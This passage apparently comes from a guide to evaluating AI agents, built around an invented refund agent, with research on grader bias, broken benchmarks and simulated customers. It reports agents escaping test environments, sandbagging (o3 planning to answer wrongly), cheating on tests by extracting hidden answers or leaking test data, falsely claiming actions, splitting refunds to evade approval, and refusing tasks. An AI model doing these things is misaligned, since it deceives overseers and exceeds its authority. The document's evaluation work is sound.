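An operating range covers the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools the agent relies on, and the changes and attacks the operator expects. For the invented shop agent, the range might be requests in English from account holders about orders from the past year, while the order database is working. It includes customers who lie, because some will. Wholesale orders and requests in other languages fall outside it, so the agent should hand them over, and graders can mark whether it does. Without a written range, the shop could excuse any failure by saying the agent was never supposed to handle that case.

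The shop can look for gaps in its list of errors by using the four levels at which Pan, Hong and Xie say AI systems fail. The examples in the last column come from the invented shop.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical component | The model, its data or the surrounding software produces a wrong result | The database returns an old delivery date |
| Operational loop | The agent skips a check, picks the wrong tool, retries endlessly or hands over too late | It decides a claim before the photo arrives |
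| Agentic conduct | The agent exceeds its authority or breaks rules on honesty, privacy or safety | It approves a $350 refund by itself |
| Network and governance | Several agents, or the arrangements for supervising them, let errors through or spread them | A second agent built on the same model approves the first one's mistakes |

Pan, Hong and Xie cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares as an example of the first level. Severe incidents can involve several levels. In some recent cybersecurity tests, agents found a way out of the test environment, carried on past its limits and affected real systems, which also exposed weak oversight. Pan, Hong and Xie assign these incidents to all four levels. Assigning an incident to every level doesn't help much in deciding what to fix first, so the levels seem more useful as a checklist than for sorting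 errors.

### Sorting errors by severity

The levels describe where an error arises, but not how much it matters. The shop should settle that before it counts any errors, since someone who already knows that the agent made 14 errors of one kind may be tempted to call that kind minor. It might use these classes:

- Severe: the agent pays money into the wrong account, reveals one customer's order to another, or pays more than $200 without approval.
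- Serious: the agent pays a refund that the policy doesn't allow, or refuses one that it does.
- Minor: the agent asks for an unnecessary photo, or hands over a request it should have decided.

A severe error is one of a kind that the operator has said in advance is intolerable even when rare. The 120 undue refunds and 80 wrongful refusals each week are all serious errors, but the shop counts them separately because it bears the cost of the refunds, while customers bear most of the cost of the refusals.

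Pan, Hong and Xie give a simple measure that combines frequency and severity:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

Suppose an undue refund costs the invented shop $30 and a wrongful refusal costs it $50 in lost business. The average wrong decision then costs (120 × 30 + 80 × 50) / 200 = $38, and the risk is 0.10 × 38 = $3.80 per request. Suppose also that one request in 10,000 leads to a leak of customer data that costs $20,000. The error rate rises only from 10% to 10.01%, but the risk rises by $2 per request, an increase of more than half. At 2,000 requests a week, such a leak would happen about once every five weeks, and a sample of a few hundred decisions would probably miss it. Severe errors therefore need a separate count and often separate tests.

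### Judging a decision by what the agent could know

A customer sends a photo of a cracked lamp that cost $80, and the agent refunds the customer, as the policy requires. The returned lamp is intact because the photo showed a different one. The shop has lost money, but the agent decided correctly on the information it could get. If it had refunded the customer without looking at a photo, and the lamp had been cracked, its decision would have been wrong even though the outcome was fine. When an inspection exposes a false claim, the grader still has to check whether the agent could have known it was false.

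People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which participants judged decisions after learning their outcomes. Outcome bias is the tendency to let the result affect the judgement even when it adds no relevant information about the decision. To isolate this bias, Baron and Hershey gave participants everything the decision maker knew, including the probabilities.

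In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The researchers asked eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

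A second experiment, with 41 students, tested whether outcomes affect how people judge a decision by drawing attention to particular arguments, as a death draws attention to the risk of surgery. The evidence supported this for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions or for diagnostic tests, so attention can explain only part of the effect.

The third used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so hidden skill or knowledge could not affect the outcome. On a scale from −30 to 30, its 40 participants rated a choice about 10 points higher when it won. Even the result of the rejected option changed the ratings. When a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

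In the fourth, 29 participants also predicted how competent the physician would be in future. They knew that other staff carried out the operation, but they still predicted greater competence after a success. The researchers had left out the ratings of participants who thought that outcomes should count.

In the last experiment, participants trusted a decision maker more after a worse choice that won than after a better choice that lost. They imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. Some participants read that the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. A black card suggests that the unknown deck is less than half red, so switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one. When the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the student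 choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and they still gave 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Most of those asked in the original study thought outcomes irrelevant, but the newer result means an operator can't assume its graders do. Neither study had a group that learned no outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

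Students and online volunteers are not trained graders, and Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that the bias weakens with seniority. Still, a warning is probably not enough, because even people who reject outcome bias show it. Model judges may have a similar weakness. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), an explicit warning didn't reduce the influence of earlier scores on a judge, though this was tested with only one model on one task. It is safer for the shop to hide the outcome by cutting each trace off at the decision, so that graders don't see later complaints, inspection results or payment disputes.

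### When outcomes should count

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. A good trace removes much of this uncertainty, but a complaint is still a reason to read the trace.

Outcomes also help guide similar decisions in future. One fake photo is weak evidence against the refund policy, but if the shop inspects 500 refunded items and finds that 100 photos were fake, it should probably stop relying on photos. The agent's past decisions remain right under the old policy, and graders apply the new one from the day it takes effect.

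In some jobs, the agent can see the outcome before it finishes. For example, a coding agent that can run its program's tests has no excuse for handing in a program that fails them.

A good result can also hide bad reasoning. Suppose the refund agent believes the time limit is 14 days and refuses an unused item on day 45. The refusal is right, but the same mistake would lead the agent to wrongly turn away a customer on day 20. Pan, Hong and Xie count a right answer that follows invalid reasoning as a failure. A grader who looks only at the answer will miss this kind of failure. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists missing it among the known biases of model judges, under the name "fallacy oversight".

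In these cases the customer got the right answer, so counting them as ordinary errors would mix them with wrong decisions. The shop can record them separately as right decisions on wrong grounds. To spot them, graders should rely mainly on what the agent looked up and did, not on its explanation.

### What traces add to the list

Even a careful list will have gaps. Staff at the invented shop might read the agent's traces and find that it split a $240 request into two refunds of $120, each below the limit for staff approval. They might also find that it promised the money would arrive the next day, which nobody had thought to forbid.

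In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests grading criteria and then builds automatic checks to match the user's own grades. The practitioners assessed a model that extracted up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift.

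Participants sometimes added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted one they already had. Two began by rejecting any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another hadn't considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike". Some went back and changed earlier grades, while one gave bad grades to outputs they didn't think were bad in order to stay consistent.

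The study was small, and participants had up to 40 minutes with a task most hadn't chosen. A shop with a written policy would probably see less drift. But later work describes similar changes in other settings. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports on model judges in educational software. One check for excessive praise flagged any answer with three or more praise phrases close together, and the team had to rewrite it to require a clear and dominant pattern. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators drifted over three rounds, merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions and favoured answers with many references, even doubtful ones. Separate questions for each decision point should make such merging harder.

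Other researchers have tried to use drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that helps users work out criteria by comparing outputs within and between score groups. *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for criteria where solutions to the same task diverge. An operator can do this by hand, running the agent twice on the same request and asking whether the point where the runs diverge matters to the job.

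### Explore, freeze, test

Drift can reflect what graders have learned, but it can also lower the standard to fit the agent's decisions. Suppose the invented shop grades 100 traces and finds 10 wrong decisions. Four are refunds for unused items returned a few days late, and the graders decide that "30 days" means "about a month". The error rate falls from 10% to 6%, although the agent hasn't changed. A more generous limit may be good for the shop, but the owner should choose it for that reason and then apply it to refusals as well, because some of the agent's refusals on day 33 would now count as errors.

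If the shop fixes its standard before reading any traces, it will miss errors such as the split refund. If it keeps revising the standard while it measures the agent, the score depends on the revisions. The usual solution is to use separate traces for learning and measuring:

1. Read one set of traces, write down every new kind of error, and revise the decision points and severity classes.
2. Stop when new traces rarely add anything. By the rule of three, 50 randomly chosen traces in a row with no new kind of error suggest that such errors appear in fewer than about 6% of traces.
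3. Freeze the standard, with a date and a version number.
4. Grade a fresh set of traces that nobody used in writing it.

New kinds of error can still appear in the last step. The shop records them for the next version of the standard and reports the score under the frozen version. If a new error is severe, the shop should also immediately stop the agent from repeating it, because the freeze applies only to how the agent is scored. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely settle the criteria before judging outputs, so any freeze is temporary.

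A clearly worded standard can still be wrong. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an automatic procedure clarified rubrics without using human grades. Model judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. The person responsible for refunds has to use actual cases to settle what an unclear rule means.

### When competent experts disagree

The policy covers unused items, but a jacket that someone wore for an hour could count as used or unused. Two experienced staff members may disagree about the same trace. They should first check whether they disagree about a fact, which they can look up, or about the meaning of a rule, which the owner can settle. In the EvalGen study, one participant wanted "Nike" left out when it came from a hashtag, and another wanted to keep the name and drop only the hash sign. The same automatic check matched the second participant's grades but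 not the first's, and more grading couldn't fix this because the participants wanted different rules.

Some disagreements remain because the job requires judgement, as when doctors weigh the risks of an operation. The reference decision can then be a set of options. Each expert chooses an option and explains it, without consulting the others or seeing the agent's choice, since seeing it might lead them to widen the set to include it. The set contains every option that at least one expert can defend to the others.

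Another approach draws on Baron and Hershey's rating scale, which separates a decision that is "incorrect, but not unreasonable" from one that is inexcusable. An operator could count only the inexcusable decisions as errors and report the contested ones separately. The operator can also measure how often experts disagree with one another, which helps interpret how often they disagree with the agent.

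When graders count a wide range of decisions as acceptable, the agent looks better and unequal treatment can go unnoticed. If the refund agent accepts one worn jacket and refuses another just like it, a grader may find both decisions acceptable. A shop that wants to treat these customers alike needs a rule for worn jackets, or should have the agent hand such requests to a person.

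## Choosing and checking the test cases

Once its standard is frozen, the invented shop knows how to grade a decision, but it still has to choose which decisions to grade. A test case consists of a starting situation (the customer's request, the records the agent can look up and the date), a reference decision, and a way to check what the agent did. Easy requests make any agent look good, and a mistake in a reference decision causes a right answer to be graded as wrong.

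### Where cases come from

| Source | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Many real requests that staff have already decided | Customers who gave up, and often the customer's own words |
| Live traffic | Requests in the proportions the agent will face | Most rare events, and any reference decision |
| Cases written by experts | Rare or dangerous situations | Whatever the experts don't think of, and how often each situation occurs |
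| Simulated users | Whole conversations that are cheap to repeat | Much of the vagueness and impatience of real people |
| Past failures | A check that old faults stay fixed | Errors that nobody noticed, and cases the agent gets right |

Someone has to decide each past request again under the current standard before the shop uses it as a test case, because the clerk's original decision isn't necessarily correct. If staff got 5% of old requests wrong and the shop used their decisions as the answer key, an agent that followed the policy perfectly would score only 95%.

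A recorded live conversation is useful only up to the agent's first reply. Suppose the customer in the recording answered a question about the delivery date, but the agent under test asks for a photo instead. The recording contains no answer to that request, so a person or a program has to play the customer.

Experts can write cases for events too rare to turn up in a sample, such as a customer trying to get someone else's address. These cases can show that the agent is capable of a severe error, but not how often it will make one, because nobody knows how often such a customer will appear.

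A team can also make variants of its existing cases. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reword requests ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"), change the date format in the data, or make a tool time out. They then divide the agent's accuracy on the variants by its accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1. An agent that gets 90 of 100 original requests right and 81 of the reworded ones scores 0.9. Ten rewordings of one request shouldn't count as ten cases in an error rate, though, because an agent that misunderstands the rule will probably fail all of them.

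### Past failures

Suppose the shop saves every wrong decision that anyone notices until it has 80. The agent has failed every case, so its error rate on the set starts at 100%. After some repairs, it fails only 4, or 5%. Neither figure estimates its error rate on live requests, because the shop included only cases the agent had failed. The set probably also overrepresents wrongful refusals, since those are the errors that customers complain about.

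Some of the improvement is due to chance, because the agent's choices are partly random. A case it fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing on the next attempt even if nothing was fixed.

The set is still useful for finding regressions, which are old faults that return after a change to the model, the instructions or the tools. The shop can run all 80 cases after every change and investigate each failure. It should keep these 80 cases separate from the ones it uses to estimate the error rate.

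### Sampling hard cases on purpose

Some kinds of request deserve more attention than their number alone would justify. Suppose 5% of the shop's refund requests are high-value disputes, where the customer wants between $100 and $200 and contests the shop's records. The agent gets 30% of these wrong and about 9% of the rest. In a week of 2,000 requests, it makes 30 errors in the 100 disputes and 170 in the other 1,900, for the usual total of 200.

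A random sample of 200 requests would contain only about 10 disputes, too few to measure the error rate on disputes. The shop therefore draws a stratified sample, dividing the past ten weeks' requests into two groups (strata), disputes and all other requests, and grading 100 random decisions from each. It finds 30 errors among the disputes and 9 among the rest. Adding these up gives 39 errors in 200 decisions, or 19.5%. That is almost twice the true rate, because disputes make up half of the sample but only a twentieth of the traffic.

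To correct this, the shop multiplies each group's error rate p by the group's share of traffic W:

overall error rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ = 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.1005

That is about 10%. The standard error needs the same weights:

standard error = √( W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 100 decisions from each group, it comes to 2.7 percentage points.

| How the shop picks 200 decisions | Disputes graded | Standard error, disputes (points) | Standard error, overall (points) |
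|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all requests | about 10 | about 14 | 2.1 |
| 100 from each group | 100 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

The stratified sample gives a much better estimate for disputes and a slightly worse one for the overall rate, because half the grading goes to a small part of the traffic. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong decision in a dispute is.

The shop has to define the groups by something it knows about every request, such as the amount, or it can't work out each group's share of requests. It also has to update those shares. If disputes rise to 10% of requests after Christmas, the overall error rate rises to 11.1% even though the agent is no worse at either kind of request. Cases written by experts have no share of traffic, so the shop reports their results separately.

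### A copy of the shop's systems

Testing the agent on the shop's live systems would send real money to customers, so the shop needs a copy of the order database and a payment tool that records refunds without making them. Sierra's public test, tau-bench, works this way. It has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, each with a simulated customer, a written policy and a database that the agent can read and change. A program compares the database's final state with the expected one, and in some tasks also checks the agent's messages for required information.

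The copy has to match the records as they stood when the customer wrote. If one run pays a refund and the next run of the same case starts from the changed records, a good agent will see that the customer already has the money and refuse to pay again. The grader would then mark a sensible decision as wrong, so the shop should restore the original records before every run.

It also has to set the clock back, because a lamp that was 20 days old when the customer asked to return it may be 120 days old by the time of the test. Researchers at Princeton University keep a cleaned version of the tau-bench airline tasks, and its *Benchmark* page lists the faults they removed, including past dates that make a request impossible.

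*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) puts requirements like these into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Under the checklist, a test's developers should clear leftover data, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment. OSWorld, a test of computer use, relied on live websites that later changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section. As a result, the test understated one agent's success rate in that section by 28 percentage points. The checklist also includes detecting outages in outside services and stopping the test when they occur, so that an unavailable tool doesn't count against the agent.

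### Simulated customers and real people

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a customer who wants a particular thing. It can hold thousands of conversations at little cost, but two studies that replaced it with people on tau-bench found large differences.

In the larger study, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 tasks, using the same GPT-5.2-based agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A team that tested only with that simulator would have expected a failure rate of 22%, compared with the 36% found with people.

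The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite by a word-matching measure, compared with 15% of people's. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also less likely than people to accuse the agent of anything when a conversation went badly.

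Making a simulator more lifelike proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions in light of their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following their assigned role.

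The results also depend on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the simulator, and the agent's success rate on the retail tasks moved from 67.0% to 75.9%. People in four countries then played the customer in 18 of these tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

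The difference on the hardest tasks is partly due to how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. They picked tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulator, so it could hardly do worse with people, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. Across all 18 tasks, the agent's success rate averaged 50% with the simulator and 45.2% with US participants, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

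A single average also hides differences between customers. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A shop that tests with one polite, standard-English simulator would miss such a gap.

The people in both studies followed a script and had no money of their own at stake, so real customers may differ from them too. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full set with simulators and a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold.

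Simulated customers should also argue with the agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer was told to push for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar. For a refund agent, this difference could matter more than the overall score.

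### When the test is wrong

Zhu and colleagues gave the tau-bench airline tasks to an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the tasks the do-nothing agent passed, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that can't be changed. A good agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never replies also passes because it changes nothing.

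The same thing could happen in the invented shop's test. If 30% of its cases call for a refusal and the grader looks only at payments, an agent that does nothing scores 30%. The policy requires the agent to explain a refusal, so the grader should check for the explanation as well.

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten widely used tests of agents. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or fail despite having it. Seven had graders that could misjudge the result, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the files that graded it and score 100% without solving any tasks.

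Other faults in tau-bench penalised agents that were right. For *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand and found answer keys that broke the test's policy. The airline policy allows compensation for a delay only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. In one task the customer does neither, but the key requires the agent to send a $150 certificate. Another key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected an equally valid one with three free bags. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks, the simulated customer's instructions lacked details. For example, one customer was told to pay with "the credit card" but had two.

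Princeton's *Benchmark* page reports known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and cites the *SABER* paper. After correcting the tasks, Cuadron and colleagues retested three models.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 rose from last place to first. With only 50 tasks, the original scores were so close that their order may have been due to chance. Some of the increase may also come from the fuller instructions, which made the simulated customers easier to serve.

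Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks without knowing of the earlier work. They found faults in 25: nine answers that contradicted the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight errors in the database or grading. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent would get right five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. But the audit had started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. This method finds tests that reject right answers but tends to miss those that accept wrong ones, so the corrected score may be too high.

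Newer tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro because the older programming test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions had ended up in models' training data. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects and grades a model's code with automatic tests. The best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

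OpenAI withdrew its advice in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all tasks in the test. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken, or 34.1% of all tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test is broken. It sorts the faults into four kinds, all of which could occur in a refund test.

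| Fault | In SWE-bench Pro | In the invented refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They demand details that the task never mentioned | The grader requires one exact phrase in the refusal |
| Underspecified prompt | It leaves out something the hidden tests require | The customer has two orders and can't tell the agent which one they mean |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | The grader checks the amount but not the account |
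| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behaviour | The agent's copy of the policy has an old time limit |

The reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults in the other 445. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the test. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that the tests were too weak to detect.

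OpenAI blames much of this on the source of the tasks. Programmers wrote the original problem descriptions for one another, often during long discussions, and wrote the tests to check one particular solution. A shop that turns old support tickets into test cases runs the same risk, because the clerk who settled a ticket may have relied on a phone call that the ticket doesn't mention.

### Checking the cases before trusting the score

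The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing, then one that refunds every request. Any case that either agent passes needs a closer look, and their overall scores show how high an agent can score without assessing the requests. If 70% of the shop's cases call for a refund, an agent that always gives one could score 70%.

An experienced employee should also solve every case, using only the agent's tools and information and without seeing the reference decision. If the grader rejects the result, either the employee or the case is wrong, and the shop can find out which before it tests the agent. At five minutes a case, 200 cases take about 17 hours. The employee should then enter a plausible wrong decision, such as a refund to the wrong account, to check that the grader rejects it.

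The first test runs can reveal faults that both checks missed. Zhu and colleagues advise looking into odd patterns. If an agent keeps failing easy cases, the cases may be impossible, and if it succeeds only on hard ones, it may have found a shortcut. The shop should review a random share of the passes as well as the failures. Whoever decides whether a case is faulty shouldn't know whether the agent passed it, or they may remove only the cases that hurt the score.

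Repairing a case is usually better than removing it or making the request clearer. Real customers write "the credit card" when they have two, and a good agent asks which one. The shop should keep the vague message, give the simulated customer an answer to that question, and accept any decision the policy allows.

### Leaked answers and recognisable tests

An agent can also pass a test by looking up the answer instead of doing the task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was supposed to reproduce a result by running code. It instead found the result in the test's public dataset, and it acknowledged that the dataset was for testing AI agents.

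The invented shop could leak answers to the agent without publishing anything. If it copies today's order database into the test, the records for an old request may already contain the clerk's refund. The shop should search everything the agent can reach for the reference decisions and later events in the same case, then check the traces to see whether the agent opened any of them. It should also exclude cases used as examples in the agent's instructions.

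A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Schoen and others (2025) in which o3, an OpenAI model, reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would lead to a penalty and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another run, it considered underperforming in a test of its abilities but then answered honestly. These examples show that such reasoning occurs, but not how often, and they don't come from customer service. A refund agent that notices a test could instead follow the policy more carefully than it does with real customers, which would make its score too high. The shop can make its test harder to recognise by using realistic names, order numbers and messages. It can also compare the results with those from shadow running, in which the agent works on real requests but its decisions have no effect.

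## Grading the agent's decisions

Each test case needs a grader to decide whether the agent handled it correctly. The grader can be a program, a human expert or a model judge, and the invented shop will probably need all three. Each grader has to check what the agent did, because the agent's messages may not match its actions.

### Saying and doing

Suppose an agent tells a customer that it has processed their refund, but it never called the refund tool. The customer leaves satisfied, and the invoice is still open. This hypothetical example comes from Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, on Salesforce's engineering blog. Any agent can fail this way because a model's messages and its tool calls are separate outputs. The same agent can make the call in one run and only say that it did in the next.

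Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs in published runs of tau2-bench, the successor to the customer service test tau-bench. Of 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families, 1,730 failed. In 616 of these failures (36%, or about 6% of all runs), the agent claimed success in its last message. Agents did so in 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani thinks such checks may discourage false claims, but one set of tasks can't establish this.

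The figures probably overstate how often agents claim to have done something when they did nothing. Advani identified the claims by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully", and people agreed with the labels in 91.5% of the 200 failures they checked. But a run also fails if the agent does the wrong thing. An agent that refunds the wrong amount and truthfully reports the refund could be counted, and so could an agent that acted correctly but was marked as failing because the answer key was wrong.

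### What each grader can settle

A program can compare the shop's database before and after a run. If the reference decision is a refund of $80, the program checks that the agent made one payment of $80 to the original card and changed nothing else. In CRMAgentBench, the Salesforce test that Banerjee describes, a run passes only if the agent used the right tools in the required order, produced the right final state and made no forbidden or unintended changes. An agent that refunds the right invoice but also alters another customer's record fails.

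Some of these checks don't need a reference decision, so the shop can run them on all 2,000 requests a week. A program can check that every message announcing a refund has a matching payment, and that every payment over $200 has staff approval. It won't find the 120 undue refunds, though, because each one appears in the records as a normal payment.

Programs can also be too rigid. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts graded runs by agents that carry out tasks on websites. The tests' own rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, partly because they rejected runs over trivial differences. A refund leaves a tidier record than a browsing session, so the shop's checks should do better, but they still can't be used to tell whether a photo shows a cracked lamp.

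| Grader | Can settle | Struggles with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Amounts, accounts, approvals, unintended changes | Photos, explanations, anything the rules don't spell out | Writing the checks |
| Human expert | Unclear cases and work with no answer key | Grading thousands of runs consistently | Several minutes per decision |
| Model judge | Whether a long trace appears to follow written rules | Claims that sound right but are false | Human grades to find out how often it errs |

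### When the route matters

A grader can judge many decisions by the final state alone. A grader who required one particular sequence of steps would fail agents that found another sensible one. It is safer to specify only the steps that are required or forbidden.

The agent's steps need grading when they can do harm that the final state doesn't show. For example, the agent might open another customer's order without changing anything in the database. The steps also need grading when the right result depended on luck. Suppose the agent split a $240 refund to avoid staff approval, and the customer really was owed the money. A check of the total refunded would pass. But the approval rule exists to catch refunds that aren't owed, and the agent would have avoided approval for those too.

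Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a result a corrupt success. They ran three models on tau-bench and counted a success only if it also passed six checks. The agent had to follow the policy, describe the policy correctly, report data correctly, do what it said it had done, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

| Model, retail tasks | Success by the test's own grading | Success with the six checks |
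|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |

Mistral and Kimi swapped ranks. Across the retail and airline tasks, between 27% and 78% of each model's successes were corrupt. One of GPT-5's recurring faults was the one in Banerjee's example, where the agent agreed to do something once the customer had confirmed it but then didn't call the tool.

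GPT-5 also applied the six checks, including to its own runs. People confirmed 94% to 95% of the corrupt successes it reported in the airline tasks, so it raised few false alarms there. But they seem to have reviewed only the cases it flagged, so their review can't show how many violations it missed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying.

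*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that an automatic checker found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that got full marks on tau2-bench. Across all 140 Claude runs, 449 of the 723 violations were of one kind: the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The test's instructions forbid this, but few customers would notice. An operator who grades the agent's steps should sort each violation into the severity classes it has already written, so that a formatting fault doesn't count as much as a payment to a stranger.

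### One set of runs, three scores

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, showed how much the treatment of forbidden routes can matter (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

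| How METR scored the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though the model's behaviour was the same in all three. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It believes the model isn't far ahead of its competitors, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

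In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a change of environment. An agent that finds the hidden tests may have shown an ability, but that success wouldn't carry over to real work, which has no hidden answer to extract. Giving credit for such exploits makes more sense for someone who wants to know what a model could do to a computer system. The shop wants to know how its refunds will turn out, so it should decide before the test starts to count forbidden routes as errors and report their number separately.

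### What traces show that scores don't

METR could offer three scores only because it had looked for cheating. Several other teams have searched traces for problems that a pass rate would not show. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited sets of runs from 15 tests of agents. The share of runs with a problem that affected the score ranged from zero to 67%, or 331 of 494 runs, on a test called Frontier Science. Five sets had no problems. In one group of runs that people reviewed by hand, the agents had usually looked up a source and copied the answer instead of working it out, as the task required. Five of the 15 sets were chosen because they looked suspicious, so their figures don't show how common such problems are in those tests.

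Scores can also be too low. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute used automatic tools to audit 6,390 traces. One model had refused about 30% of its tasks, entering its refusals through the tool meant for submitting answers. A grader would mark those refusals as wrong answers, and a reader of the score would conclude that the model couldn't do the work. A refund agent that refuses to deal with angry customers needs a different fix from one that misreads the policy.

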